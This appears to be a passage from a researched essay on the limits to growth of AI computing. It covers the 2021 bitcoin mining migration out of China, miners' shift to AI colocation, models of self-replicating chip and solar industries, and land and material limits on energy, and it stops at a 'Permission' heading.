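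In late May 2021 the Chinese government announced a crackdown on mining. *Geographic shift* (Rauchs, 2021) reports that the network's computing fell by 38% in June. It reached its lowest daily value, 57 exahashes per second, on June 27. *Bitcoin mining* (Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, 2022) reports that computing had almost returned to its earlier level by December 21, at 194 exahashes per second, and set a record of 248 in February 2022. The daily low probably exaggerates the fall, because researchers estimate computing from the number of blocks found, which partly depends on luck.

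| Share of world mining | April 2021 | August 2021 | January 2022 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| China | 46% | 0% | 21.1% |
| United States | 16.8% | 35.4% | 37.8% |
| Kazakhstan | 8.2% | 18.1% | 13.2% |
| Russia | 6.8% | 11.2% | 4.7% |

These shares come from a few groups of miners that work together and share their data with Cambridge. China's reported share jumped from zero to 22% in September 2021 alone, and nobody could have built that many hidden sites in a month. The Cambridge researchers think many Chinese miners had never stopped and had used foreign internet connections to hide their location.

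Miners who did move their machines out of China had trouble finding somewhere to run them. *Bitcoin Miners Thwarted by Data Center Crunch* (Kochkodin, 2021) quotes Meltem Demirors of the investment firm CoinShares as saying, "Machines are no longer the bottleneck." The shortage was now in hosting, meaning buildings with power for the machines. Some Chinese miners offered 6 to 9 cents per kWh for hosting, when the usual target was under 5. The Russian hosting company BitRiver expected demand for up to 2.5 GW but had only 125 MW, according to The Business Standard's *Limited capacity, logistics to slow Chinese bitcoin miners' global shift*. Moving was also expensive. *Cryptocurrency Companies Are Leaving China in 'Great Mining Migration'* (Ostroff and Yu, 2021) describes fragile machines, high freight costs and a 25% American tariff.

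Machine prices fell even though running a machine had become more profitable. With 38% less computing in the network, each remaining machine earned about 60% more once the puzzle had adjusted. *Bitmain Suspends Sales amid China's Crackdown on Crypto Mining* (Erazo, 2021) reports that Bitmain said prices had dropped 75% since April and stopped selling machines for immediate delivery. Price data from the mining company Luxor imply a smaller fall, of about 45%. In November, bitcoin reached a record of $69,000 while machines still cost 15–20% less than in the spring. *Spot bitcoin mining hardware prices are lagging behind BTC's rally* (The Block, 2021) reports that many machines were sitting in warehouses.

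Prices should behave this way when a shortage of powered sites limits growth. But old H100s have risen in value, which makes AI in early 2026 look more like mining during the machine shortage.

The recovery was faster than some in the industry expected. In July 2021 a researcher at Compass Mining said there was "absolutely no way" all the displaced machines would be running again by the end of the year. He may still have been right about those machines, because part of the recovery came from new machines miners had ordered before the ban and from hidden mining in China. Kazakhstan took in many of the displaced miners but soon had power cuts, and its share of world mining fell.

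### Why AI responds less to the price of power

At December 2026 prices, a Bitcoin mining machine that uses 20 joules per terahash earns about $42 per MWh of electricity, while an AI cloud earns $1,100 to $1,400 per MWh. Electricity at $100 per MWh would therefore shut down nearly every mining machine but take less than a tenth of the AI cloud's revenue.

AI hardware also costs far more per kilowatt of power it draws than mining hardware. An S19 Pro mining machine cost about $770 per kilowatt at the order price and $3,700 at the height of the shortage. Foxconn estimates that an AI data center with Nvidia's Rubin chips costs $47,000 per kilowatt, although that includes the building. An AI company can therefore rarely afford to leave its hardware idle until power is cheap, as a miner with old, paid-off machines can.

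Miners also compete for a fixed reward, so their total revenue stays the same when they double their computing. AI companies that double theirs can serve more customers or train a better model, so their total revenue may grow. The price of AI computing could still fall if capacity grew faster than demand, but no rule forces it to.

Every guess a mining machine makes is worth the same, so identical machines should switch off at the same electricity price. AI jobs differ in value, so when power is expensive, an AI company can pause the least urgent ones and keep running the rest.

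The comparison with mining would become more useful if AI chips got very cheap. Electricity would then be a large part of the cost of computing, and AI companies would have more reason to locate where power is cheap, as miners do.

### From mining to AI

Mining chips can't run AI models, but mining sites have land, substations and grid connections that an AI company might otherwise wait years for. Many large miners have started renting out their sites or filling them with AI chips.

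Core Scientific, an American miner, earned $215.4 million in the third quarter of 2026 from colocation, the business of renting powered space to customers who bring their own chips. That was nearly 60% more than in the previous quarter, and the company billed customers for 485 MW (NewsBTC's *Core Scientific's AI Colocation Revenue Jumps to $215M as Mining Role Shrinks*, 2026). Colocation brought in 92% of its revenue, and the company planned to stop mining by the end of the year (Chowdhary's *Core Scientific Exits Bitcoin Mining by End of 2026*, 2026).

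If customers had the full 485 MW for the whole quarter, Core Scientific earned

$215.4 million ÷ (485 MW × 2,208 hours) ≈ $200 per MWh

or about $1.8 billion a year per gigawatt. That is nearly five times what mining earns per MWh at December prices, and a miner also has to buy the machines. But the $200 isn't all payment for scarce power, because it also covers the building and cooling and may include electricity that Core Scientific buys for its customers. It is about a sixth of what an AI cloud earns per MWh.

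Other miners have also moved into AI computing. IREN's quarterly revenue from its AI cloud rose from $71 million to $200 million while its mining revenue fell from $67 million to $28 million, according to NewsBTC's *IREN's Bitcoin Mining Revenue Falls as AI Cloud Sales Nearly Triple* (2026). An AI cloud provides the chips as well as the site, so IREN's growth also depends on chip supply. ChinaTechNews' *Bitcoin mining capitulation* (2026) reports that Hut 8 had AI contracts worth $26.6 billion by the summer of 2026.

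Riot had $38 billion of AI data center contracts by November. It sold 20,264 bitcoins in nine months, for about $1.5 billion, mainly to pay for data centers (NewsBTC's *Riot Sells More Than 20,000 Bitcoin as AI Data-Centre Contracts Reach $38B*, 2026). Converting a site is expensive because a typical mining shed is cooled by fans and has little backup power, while AI racks need liquid cooling and reliable power. The contract totals cover many years of payments, which the miners will receive only if they finish the buildings and their customers stay in business.

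The difficulty of Bitcoin's mining puzzle fell by about a fifth between November 2025 and late July 2026 as miners switched off machines, partly because they were moving to AI and partly because bitcoin's price had fallen. By the end of November 2026, the difficulty was back within about 7% of its peak, even though companies such as Core Scientific were leaving mining. Other miners had evidently added machines, probably where power is cheap but the site is too remote or the supply too unreliable for an AI data center.

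## Could automated chip factories reproduce themselves?

An automated chip factory could not reproduce itself, because it makes only chips and buys its lithography machines, pure chemicals and buildings from other companies. A much larger group of automated industries could reproduce itself, and by recent estimates it might double in size about once a year. Leading-edge chip production would probably double more slowly, at least at first, because its tools take a long time to make and install.

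### Machines that make all their own parts

An industrial system replicates itself if it makes all of its own parts and assembles them into a working copy. Its closure is the share of those parts it can make. A system with 96% closure still needs the other 4% from outside.

That small share can limit how fast the number of factories grows. Suppose a 100-ton factory can build a copy of itself in a year if it receives four tons of parts from outside. If it could make those parts too, one factory would become 1,024 in ten years. But if the outside supplier never sends more than four tons a year, there will be only 11, because four tons is enough for one new factory, however many already exist. To keep the factories doubling, the supplier would have to double its output every year.

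Designers can raise closure by adding a machine that makes a missing part, but that machine has parts of its own. If a factory starts with 1,000 kinds of parts, and the equipment for making each kind adds half a new kind on average, the list grows to

1,000 ÷ (1 − 0.5) = 2,000 kinds

If each kind adds 0.9 of a new one, the list grows to 10,000. If each adds one or more, it never ends.

The mathematician John von Neumann began the serious study of machine reproduction in the 1940s. A common objection at the time was that a machine able to copy itself must contain a full description of itself, which would have to include a description of the description, and so on forever. Von Neumann imagined a machine that is surrounded by spare parts and follows instructions on a tape. It picks up parts one at a time, throws back any that the tape doesn't call for, and joins the rest together. When the new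 machine is complete, the old one copies the tape and inserts the copy, so the tape never has to contain a description of itself.

Von Neumann later gave a rigorous proof that self-reproduction is logically possible, using an abstract version of the machine on a grid of squares that can each be in one of 29 states. The proof left open whether a real factory could make its parts from raw materials, since the imagined machine is supplied with ready-made parts.

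### NASA's lunar factory

Engineers at a NASA summer study in 1980 tried to work out whether a factory on the Moon could reproduce itself. *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982) describes a 100-ton "seed" that would land, unfold into a disk 120 meters wide, and then produce its own weight in new machinery every year. Robots would dig up lunar soil, and the factory would extract elements from it, cast and cut parts, and assemble them. Solar panels would supply about 1.7 megawatts.

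The team assumed that the factory would weigh 100 tons and take one year to replicate itself. It chose 100 tons partly because four Apollo missions could carry roughly that much to the lunar surface. Its later estimates of the component weights added up to between 63 and 146 tons, which is consistent with the assumed weight. Nobody has built such a factory, and the estimates don't show that one would work.

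If each factory built one copy a year, there would be 512 factories after ten working years, with the first year spent setting up the seed. If all the factories worked together on each new copy, every copy would start helping sooner, so the number would grow about 2.7-fold a year instead of doubling and would pass 12,000 in the same time.

*Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) reports that the team aimed for 100% closure, meaning the system would produce all of its own materials and parts. The figure of 90–96% often cited in discussions of lunar factories comes from earlier studies of space factories that did not copy themselves.

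NASA's team measured the difficulty of closure by how much lunar soil the factory would have to process for each kilogram of machinery. A factory that used the same mix of 84 elements as American industry would need almost 3,000 kilograms of soil, because some of those elements are very rare on the Moon. The team's own design used only 18 elements and needed 45 kilograms. With either mix, 2 to 14 kilograms would be enough for about 90% closure. The team concluded that sending the last 5–10% from Earth might be cheaper, and that full closure was practical only if designers gave up exotic materials.

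A more recent lunar proposal, *Bootstrapping Space Industry*, deliberately starts with less than full closure. In its simple model, 12 tons of equipment land over about 20 years as the lunar industry becomes able to make more of its own parts.

### Chips and the machines that make them

Engineers call the parts that a replicating factory has to import "vitamin parts," and Freitas and Merkle quote an observation that microchips top everyone's list of these parts. Making a few ounces of chips takes many tons of equipment, so sending chips to the Moon is much easier than sending a chip factory.

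The NASA design included a chip plant anyway. Freitas and Merkle put its weight at 7 tons, although the study's summary table lists only 3 tons for electronics. The chips of 1980 were far simpler than today's. A single EUV machine now weighs 180 tons, according to *Why AGI May Not Significantly Accelerate Chip Manufacturing*, an online essay by an engineer at a Samsung chip factory in the United States. That is nearly twice the weight of the entire lunar seed. A later design by Ellery for a self-replicating machine replaces chips with vacuum tubes that a 3D printer could make.

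The equipment's weight matters little on Earth because nobody has to launch it. Full closure is also clearly possible there if the system is large enough. Freitas and Merkle cite the argument that US factories, as a group, must be able to make more factories, since something must have made the existing ones.

They also mention Ford's River Rouge complex near Detroit, which a century ago took in iron ore, coal and rubber and made nearly every part of a car. But making every part of a car factory would have been much harder, because Ford would also have needed to produce the blast furnaces, presses and machine tools.

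Even the United States relies on other countries to make leading-edge chips. TSMC's fabs depend on Dutch, German and Japanese companies, which have their own specialized suppliers, and nearly all the machines they use contain chips. A self-reproducing system would therefore have to include mines, chemical plants, optics workshops, machine-tool makers, power plants and builders in several countries. It could leave out shops, restaurants and most other businesses that serve consumers. According to the NASA study, the minimum size of a self-sufficient "machine economy" was unknown. It is still unknown for an economy that makes leading-edge chips.

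### What people still do in a fab

Leading-edge fabs already process wafers with almost no manual work. Overhead vehicles carry sealed boxes of wafers between machines, and software routes each box. The Samsung engineer writes that people mainly maintain and repair the equipment. Others study defects and adjust the process, and the engineer builds AI systems to help them.

Machines already do the repetitive work in a finished fab, so replacing the remaining people would not increase its output much. The essay defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that does all digital office work at ten times human speed. It estimates that AGI would raise annual growth in leading-edge capacity from 14% to about 17–18% over the next two or three years, even with working humanoid robots. At that rate, capacity would double in a little over four years instead of about five.

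The engineer calls this estimate a guess, and it looks too low. If chipmakers had about 300 EUV machines in 2025, ASML's production plans would increase that number by 22–24% a year through 2028 without help from AGI. Wafer output will grow more slowly than the number of machines, because newer processes use EUV for more layers. Still, chipmakers already plan to expand at about the rate the engineer thought would require a technological revolution.

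The essay is more convincing about how hard it would be to use robots for repairs. A robot that confuses two similar seals could disable an EUV machine worth about $300 million, so fabs would test robots for months before trusting them. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) reports that in 2026 AI-controlled robots could fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes. These tasks tolerate far more mistakes than repairing an EUV machine does.

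Robots would probably help more in building and equipping fabs than in running them, because skilled installers are scarce and optics workers take years to train. The Samsung engineer replies that people can fill many of the vacancies, since the shortest technician courses take 8–10 weeks. Courses that short may prepare people for entry-level jobs in a fab, but not for polishing EUV mirrors.

### The case for doubling every year

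Estimated growth is much faster for the economy as a whole. Davidson and Hadshar (2025), in *The Industrial Explosion*, expect growth to speed up in stages. AI would first direct human workers, which might raise physical output about tenfold. This figure is roughly the product of a twofold gain from better work, a threefold gain from better-run companies and a twofold gain from office workers moving into manual jobs. Robots would then replace the human workers and build more robots and factories. Eventually, very small machines might do the building.

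They estimate the speed of the robot stage in two ways. The first compares what factories are worth with what they produce. American manufacturers had about $5.4 trillion of buildings and equipment in 2022 and added $2.6 trillion of value that year. If all of that value went into more buildings and equipment, replacing the existing stock would take

$5.4 trillion ÷ $2.6 trillion a year ≈ 2.1 years

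Davidson and Hadshar think better management by AI could make this two to four times faster, so they estimate a year or less. The calculation assumes that the mines, power plants and builders that supply manufacturers could expand just as easily.

The second method is to estimate how long a robot would take to pay for itself. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that works around the clock and is twice as productive would do $240,000 of work a year, so at a price of $100,000 it would pay for itself in five months. But that price assumes existing factories, and repeatedly doubling the number of robots would require new factories. Accounting for them lengthens the estimate to one or two years, and removing the cost of human engineers and managers shortens it to about one year.

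Both results are rough. The last doubling of the world's industrial robots took six years. Davidson and Hadshar end their appendix with a more cautious estimate, that the first doublings would take on the "order of a few years".

Binder (2026), in *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1*, includes the suppliers by using the US government's input-output tables, which record what each of about 400 industries buys from the others. Binder, a researcher at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, looked for the fastest rate at which all of these industries could grow together. In that state, each industry's output covers three uses:

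output = materials used up + replacement of worn-out equipment + growth rate × equipment in use

Suppose an economy has one industry, in which $100 of equipment produces $100 of goods a year. If production uses up $30 of those goods and another $10 replaces worn-out equipment, the remaining $60 can become new equipment. The economy then grows at a continuous rate of 60% a year and doubles in 14 months.

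With the real tables, Binder found a doubling time of 9 months to 1.2 years. This assumes that robots do all the work, that factories run nearly nonstop and that nobody consumes any of the output. With some consumption, the doubling time was 1.2 to 2.2 years. Today's economy grows much more slowly because people consume about four-fifths of what it produces, and because extra factories would have no workers.

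Reaching that pace would take time because today's economy makes too little machinery and too many consumer goods. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2* estimates that the first doubling of energy production would take four to five years, and the second about two more years.

Most economists expect AI to add at most a few percentage points to yearly growth. Binder argues that such forecasts implicitly assume that full automation won't happen, and contrasts them with the much more radical expectations of people closer to AI, such as the researcher Carl Shulman. If so, the disagreement is mainly about whether robots will be able to do nearly every physical job, which we can't learn from input-output tables.

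| Estimate | What doubles | Doubling time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Davidson and Hadshar | Robots and factories, at first | About 1 year, perhaps a few |
| Binder, today's methods | The whole automated economy | 9 months to 1.2 years |
| Binder, with some consumption | The whole automated economy | 1.2–2.2 years |
| Samsung engineer | Leading-edge chip capacity | 4.1–4.5 years |
| ASML's plans, without AGI | EUV machines in use | About 3.3 years |

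Growth could also accelerate. Davidson and Hadshar expect the growth rate to double after every one to five doublings in the number of robots, because manufacturers learn to make things more cheaply as they make more of them. If the growth rate doubled after every three doublings, and the first three took a year each, the next three would take six months each and the three after that three months each. Twelve doublings would take less than six years. Davidson and Hadshar use animals as a rough upper limit on the growth rate. Fruit flies can double their numbers in days, and rats in about six weeks.

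They caution that any type of equipment that gets cheaper more slowly than the rest could hold back growth. EUV machines are an obvious candidate.

### Why chips could fall behind

Long construction times matter more the faster an economy grows. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3* illustrates this with an economy that makes only one kind of equipment, which starts working some time after the economy produces it. Today's new equipment then comes from the output of the smaller stock that existed one delay ago, so

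growth rate = yearly output per unit of equipment × e^(−growth rate × delay)

The table shows the solution to this equation for equipment that produces 0.8 times its own value a year and for equipment that is ten times as productive.

| Delay | Doubling time at 0.8 times its value a year | Doubling time at 8 times its value a year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 10 months | 1 month |
| 3 months | 12 months | 2.4 months |
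| 1 year | 17 months | 5 months |
| 2.5 years | 24 months | 9 months |

Equipment that is ten times as productive doubles ten times as fast if there is no delay, but less than three times as fast with a delay of two and a half years. Binder counts only about half of the construction time as delay, because a builder doesn't buy everything on the first day. A fab that takes two to five years from decision to production therefore corresponds roughly to the last two rows.

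Some of that time is hard to shorten. The Samsung engineer says that an EUV machine takes four or five months to assemble, or seven to nine including installation, and that concrete often needs about a month to reach full strength. Binder puts the time to process an advanced wafer at 90 days and assumes that AGI could cut it to 30, but much of that time goes into chemical and physical steps, not all of which can be sped up.

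Learning to make a new process work takes even longer, typically one or two years. Computer simulations can't yet replace trial runs on real wafers, since a change at one step may cause a defect hundreds of steps later. But TSMC's yields in Arizona suggest that a company could skip much of this learning if it only wants more fabs like its existing ones.

Binder doubts that semiconductors would slow the whole economy, because they are a small part of its equipment and companies could start building fabs earlier. If the economy doubled every year and a fab took three years to build, chipmakers would have to start eight times as many fabs as they would if fabs could be built instantly. That would be affordable if chips were 1% of all investment.

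But ASML and its suppliers would also need to expand years ahead of demand, a risk that chipmakers and turbine makers have been reluctant to take. The input-output tables also put leading-edge chips in the same category as much simpler ones, so they can't show a shortage of EUV machines. In an online discussion of the first part of the series, Binder acknowledged that such a bottleneck could be hidden inside a larger industry. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 4* says that chips' long supply chains might constrain growth more than energy or mining.

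How much this matters depends on how much computing each robot needs. Binder assumes that replacing one worker takes an average of 0.23 quadrillion operations a second. At that rate, the world's roughly 50 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026 could replace about 430 million workers if they ran at their rated speed and did nothing else. An industrial expansion could then double several times before running short of chips.

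But Binder's figure depends on an estimate of the human brain's computing power, and plausible estimates span a factor of 10,000. If replacing a worker took 100 times as much computing, the same chips could replace only about 4 million people, fewer than work in American factories. Chips would then limit the expansion from the start.

### Precision and skill

Neither a human hand nor a robot hand could make an EUV mirror smooth enough, so workers use polishing machines and instruments that measure the surface repeatedly. People already make these machines, so by Davidson and Hadshar's general argument, a robot with the same abilities could make them too. Industrial arms have been more precise than human arms for over half a century, as Binder points out, but they lacked the ability to see and plan.

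Skill is a more serious obstacle. Experienced technicians often can't write down how they fix a machine, and data on physical work is expensive to collect. An AI company would probably have to record many repairs, or let robots make mistakes on real equipment. But once one robot had learned the job, the company could copy its software to the others, while each new human technician has to learn it from scratch. Robots might therefore take years to learn these jobs and then spread through the industry quickly.

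Some tasks may take longer to automate. Binder argues that if people still had to do one task in 20, the workers freed from the other 19 could take it over, and production could grow 20-fold before running out of people. This works less well if the remaining task is hard for most workers to learn, such as aligning the optics in an EUV machine, which few people can do.

### Materials and permission

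Raw materials look like a weaker limit. Mining is about 1% of American output, so even a large increase in its cost would slow the economy only slightly. Binder estimates that over the first several doublings, lower-quality ores would make copper and nickel mines two to three times as expensive to build per unit of output, and that higher mining costs would lower the economy's growth rate by only about two percentage points. Aluminum could replace copper in most wiring, but cheap oil would run out once the economy had grown severalfold. Even so, chips contain so little material that mines are unlikely to limit chip production before EUV machines do.

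Governments could slow the expansion much more. Binder's fastest estimates, with doubling times of four to eight months, leave out the time needed for permits. They also rely on methods that use more labor and less equipment, since robot labor would be cheap. Forethought's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth* says that yearly doubling would be possible even under heavy regulation. That claim is hard to reconcile with Binder's main estimate, which assumes an average delay of only six months for new structures.

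Binder also argues that no single government could stop an industrial explosion, because robot factories would move to a state or country that allowed them. This argument is plausible for robots but less so for leading-edge chips, because every fab that makes them needs machines from one Dutch company. Export controls have also already left Huawei far behind Nvidia.

An automated economy could get around a shortage of EUV machines by using chips from older processes, which need less advanced tools, but like Huawei, it would need more chips and more electricity for the same amount of computing.

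## Would energy be the final limit if factories could copy themselves?

Energy could become the final limit on AI computing on Earth, but only after chip production grew enough to use all the power people could generate. Machines that can build chip factories can also build solar panels and reactors, so automation doesn't by itself make power scarcer than chips. A shortage of land, permission or customers would probably stop the growth before computing used all the available sunlight.

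### The argument for energy

The argument has four steps:

1. If machines do all the mining, building and manufacturing, they can keep making more chips, fabs and lithography machines as long as they have materials and power.
2. Every computation on ordinary chips uses energy, and there are physical limits on how efficient those chips can become.
3. The flow of energy that people can capture is finite.
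4. Computing therefore grows until it uses all of that energy, which makes energy the last limit.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, applies a version of this argument to prices. In *The Gentle Singularity*, he imagines robots that run the whole supply chain and build more robots, chip factories and data centers. Once data center production is automated, he writes, "the cost of intelligence should eventually converge to near the cost of electricity."

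Elon Musk expects energy to replace money. *The Closed Loop* (2026), a blog post, quotes his February 2026 prediction that conventional currency "will just get in the way" once solar power, robot manufacturing, chip fabrication and AI form a closed loop. In June he wrote that "mass and energy will take the place of dollars," according to Business Today's *Could AI make money irrelevant* (2026).

In 80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI*, Shulman estimates that about 200,000 terawatts (TW) of sunlight reach the top of the atmosphere. Capturing 5–10% of it would provide over a million watts per person. A human brain runs on 20 watts, so if computers became as efficient as brains, a million watts could run the equivalent of 50,000 brains for each person.

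The fourth step holds only if no other finite resource runs out before energy does. It also doesn't establish what would limit growth before then, a period that could last decades.

### Power plants can multiply too

The strongest objection to energy being the final limit is that solar panels, turbines and reactors are manufactured goods, like chips. Robots that can build a fab can also build a power plant, and probably more easily.

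This also weakens Altman's prediction about prices. Electricity is about 7% of a typical data center's cost. That share would rise to 43% if automation made everything else 90% cheaper, but it would stay at 7% if automation made electricity 90% cheaper too. Solar modules already get about 27% cheaper each time cumulative production doubles, according to *Photovoltaics Report* (Philipps and Warmuth, 2026).

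Whichever input multiplies more slowly limits growth. Suppose a country starts with exactly enough power for its chips, and its power supply can double only ten times.

| Chips double every | Power doubles every | Limit during growth | Power reaches its ceiling | Computing reaches that ceiling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 year | 2 years | Power | Year 20 | Year 20 |
| 2 years | 1 year | Chips | Year 10 | Year 20 |

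In the second case, the country has 1,024 times its original power after ten years but only 32 times as many chips, so it can use about 3% of the power. Chips remain the limit for another ten years. If a scarce material stopped chip production at 500 times the starting level, energy would never become the limit.

If one industry grew faster than the other, a well-run economy would shift robots and steel between power plants and fabs until both grew at the same rate. Binder's input-output model calculates that common rate, and *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 4* shows which industries hold it back the most. Binder calculates a payback time for each industry, which is how long its equipment must run to produce as much of its own product as the economy, including suppliers, needs to build that equipment again.

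| Industry | Payback with today's energy sources | Payback with everything electric and solar-powered |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Electricity | 30 days | 1.6 years |
| Machine tools | 29 days | 29 days |
| Iron and steel | 18 days | 19 days |
| Computing | 10 days | 10 days |

An industry with an energy payback time of 1.6 years can't double in less than about 13 months, even if nothing else limits its growth. The whole solar-powered economy in Binder's model doubles in 17 months, so electricity accounts for most of that time. With today's fuels, the modeled economy doubles in seven months, but oil would run short and the emissions would be enormous.

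These figures support the case for energy, but they leave out what makes chips slow to produce, such as the years it takes to build a fab or train people to polish EUV mirrors. The ten-day figure for computing is only the time data centers take to do as much computing as the economy needs to build more of them.

Nuclear power gives a similar result. In Part 1 of the series, Binder estimates that at projected 2030 costs, an all-electric economy would double in about 17 months with reactors and 18 months with solar panels and four hours of batteries. Neither figure fully accounts for the time spent waiting for construction, which would slow growth more with reactors. But solar power would need much more than four hours of storage to run the machines all night.

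### How fast solar power could copy itself

According to Philipps and Warmuth, a solar panel takes about one year to generate the energy used to make it, and works for about 20 years. This energy payback time depends on sunlight. pv magazine's *India offers fastest energy payback for rooftop PV* (2021) gives 0.44 years for a rooftop system in India and 1.42 years for the same system in Canada.

Suppose that all the electricity from solar panels goes into making more panels, and that each new panel starts working immediately. With a payback time of one year, the stock grows at a continuous rate of 100% a year, and

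doubling time = ln 2 × payback time ≈ 0.69 years

or about eight months. Real panels have to travel to a site, and workers have to install and connect them. The equation for construction delays in the previous section gives the following doubling times.

| Delay before a panel produces power | Doubling time |
| --- | --- |
| None | 8 months |
| 6 months | 12 months |
| 1 year | 15 months |
| 2 years | 20 months |

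These are minimum times, because electricity that runs AI chips isn't available for making panels. If half of the electricity went to data centers, doubling would take 17 months even without a delay. Binder also points out that payback studies usually credit a panel with the fuel a power station would burn to make the same electricity. This can make the payback time look shorter than it would be in an economy run entirely on solar power.

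Solar power is growing much more slowly than its energy payback allows. Ember's *Global Electricity Review 2026* reports that solar generation has been doubling roughly every three years and rose by 636 TWh in 2025 to 2,778 TWh. With a one-year payback, making the panels that produced the extra 636 TWh took about that much energy, less than a quarter of what solar power generated that year. The solar industry could find the energy to grow faster, so other things must be limiting it, such as demand, money, grid connections and permits.

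ASML's plans would double the number of EUV machines in use in about 3.3 years, so neither industry is clearly ahead at present.

Better technology could shorten the payback time considerably. Binder designed a solar power system that would need as little energy as possible to build. Most of today's panels' weight is there to help them survive decades outdoors. Binder's panel would last one year and consist of a thin plastic film, weighing about 100 grams per square meter, that robots would unroll and staple to the ground. Making a square meter would take about 4.1 million joules, and the panel would deliver 40 watts on average, so

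4,100,000 joules ÷ 40 watts ≈ 28 hours

Cables, voltage converters, iron-air batteries and a 1,000-kilometer transmission line raise the payback time to about ten days. After adding the factories and construction delays, Binder finds the system could double in about 16 days. Different versions of the design would take between ten days and a month to double, even if materials spend up to 12 days in transit at each stage.

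Nobody has built such a system. Its light-absorbing layers would be made of perovskites, which manufacturers don't yet use on a large scale, and researchers have tested one of the battery's catalysts for only hundreds of hours. Even so, the design would have to be wrong by a large factor to be slower than building a fab. One reader objected that self-copying factories couldn't double as fast as Davidson and Hadshar suggest in their essay, because of the energy needed to make solar panels. That is a fair objection to comparing factories with fruit flies, but it doesn't rule out doubling every few weeks.

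If power could double in weeks, chips, with their long supply chains, would almost certainly be the slower of the two.

### The energy to make a chip and to run it

Running an accelerator takes far more energy than making it. Manufacturers publish carbon emissions more often than energy use, so the table converts emissions to energy. It assumes that all the emissions come from electricity, at an illustrative 0.5 kilograms of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour, and that an H100 uses 1,500 watts, including its share of the power for the site's other equipment.

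| What the estimate includes | Emissions per H100 | Equivalent electricity | Running time that uses as much |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The accelerator on its circuit board | 164 kg | 330 kWh | 9 days |
| Also the rest of the server | 514 kg | 1,030 kWh | 29 days |
| Also storage, power equipment and cooling | 1,490 kg | 2,980 kWh | 83 days |

The 164 kilograms is Nvidia's own estimate for a board with eight H100s. High-bandwidth memory accounts for 42% of it, according to *Energy-Aware Earth System Science* (2026). The larger figures come from a study of the French supercomputer Jean Zay, *Life Cycle Assessment of Pre-training the Lucie 7B Open-Source Large Language Model* (2026). According to that study, Nvidia's estimate covers only part of the manufacturing process. *Life-Cycle Emissions of AI Hardware* (2025) found figures in the same range for Google's TPUs, from 386 to 1,101 kilograms.

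The conversion is rough. Chip factories also release gases that warm the climate without using energy, so it may overstate the energy. It leaves out the energy used to build the fab, which matters more in a fast-growing economy because the fab has had less time to make chips. Binder calculates that American semiconductor plants have to run for 235 days before the electricity used in production equals the electricity used to build and equip them. In an economy that doubles every year, counting the plant would therefore raise the energy per chip by

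0.69 per year × (235 ÷ 365) years ≈ 45%

Even then, an H100 would use as much energy in four months as its manufacture took, on the highest estimate in the table.

The solar panels that power an H100 take more energy to make than the H100 does. An H100 uses about 13,100 kWh a year, so with a one-year energy payback, making its panels also takes about 13,100 kWh. That is 4 to 40 times the energy the table gives for making the H100, although the H100 costs far more than the panels. A shortage of energy would therefore slow the growth of the power supply more than chip production. With Binder's ten-day payback, making the panels and the rest of the power system would take only about 370 kWh, roughly the lowest estimate for the H100.

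### How much power the land could supply

World electricity demand was 31,779 TWh in 2025, according to Argus Media's *Solar surge halts fossil generation rise* (2026). That is an average of 3.6 TW. Reaching 10,000 TW, about 5% of the sunlight that hits the atmosphere, would take

log₂(10,000 ÷ 3.6) ≈ 11.4 doublings

This would take about eight years at eight months per doubling, or about 14 years with a one-year construction delay. Solar power alone, which averaged 0.32 TW in 2025, would need 15 doublings, or 45 years at its recent pace.

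But solar panels on land couldn't supply 10,000 TW. Binder assumes panels that turn 25% of sunlight into electricity, lose a fifth of that electricity to dust, heat and other causes, and deliver an average of 40 watts per square meter over day and night. At that rate, supplying 10,000 TW would take 250 million square kilometers of panels, about half of the Earth's total surface, land and ocean combined.

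| Share of the Earth's land covered | Average power | Doublings from today's electricity use |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% (about the size of Mongolia) | 60 TW | 4.0 |
| 10% (about as much as all cropland) | 600 TW | 7.4 |
| 100% | 6,000 TW | 10.7 |

Even these figures are optimistic, because they assume sunny sites everywhere and no gaps between panels. The off-grid solar design for the American Southwest needs about 100 square kilometers per gigawatt, or four times as much land for the same power. With that spacing, growth would reach each row's share of land two doublings earlier. More efficient panels would less than double the power, even at the theoretical maximum efficiency of about 46% for cells with two light-absorbing layers.

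Exponential growth makes the limit easy to overlook until it is close. If power doubled every year, solar panels would go from covering 1% of the land to covering all of it in less than seven years. In the last year, they would go from half of the land to all of it.

Reactors need much less land, but waste heat would eventually become a problem for any power source. 80,000 Hours' summary calls it the hardest of Earth's limits to engineer around.

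Computing could also keep growing after energy reached its limit if chips became more efficient. Ho and colleagues' central estimate suggests that chips could still become 200 times as efficient, which would let computing double another 7.6 times on the same power. That is more than the gain from expanding panels from 1% of the land to all of it.

### Materials

Binder's solar power system would exhaust the known reserves of some elements long before it covered all land. Reserves are deposits that companies can mine profitably with today's technology. The table gives amounts in millions of tonnes.

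| Element | Needed for 100 TW | Needed for 1,000 TW | Known reserves |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cesium | 0.31 | 3.1 | At most 0.19 |
| Iodine | 9.1 | 91 | 6.3 |
| Tin | 1.2 | 12 | 6.0 |
| Nickel | 26 | 259 | 140 |
| Copper | 88 | 884 | 980 |

These shortages would limit this design more than they would limit solar power in general. Binder notes that companies could extract iodine from seawater at a higher cost, and that panels without cesium should be possible. Companies can also recycle the elements in old panels, but they can't reuse the electricity that a chip has consumed.

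Copper is a more serious concern than Binder suggests. His figure for all copper resources, including deposits not yet worth mining, is 1,500 million tonnes, which is enough for only about 1,700 TW. Panels would cover little more than a quarter of the land at that point, but he writes that copper would begin to run short only after they covered most of it.

Manufacturers often find ways to use less of an expensive material. Today's solar panels contain silver, for example, but PV Tech's *ITRPV 2026* (2026) reports that the industry used less of it for the same quantity of modules. In a Forethought interview, Binder also discussed why scarce raw materials aren't a hard barrier. Shortages could still slow growth for years while mines open and engineers change their designs.

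### Permission

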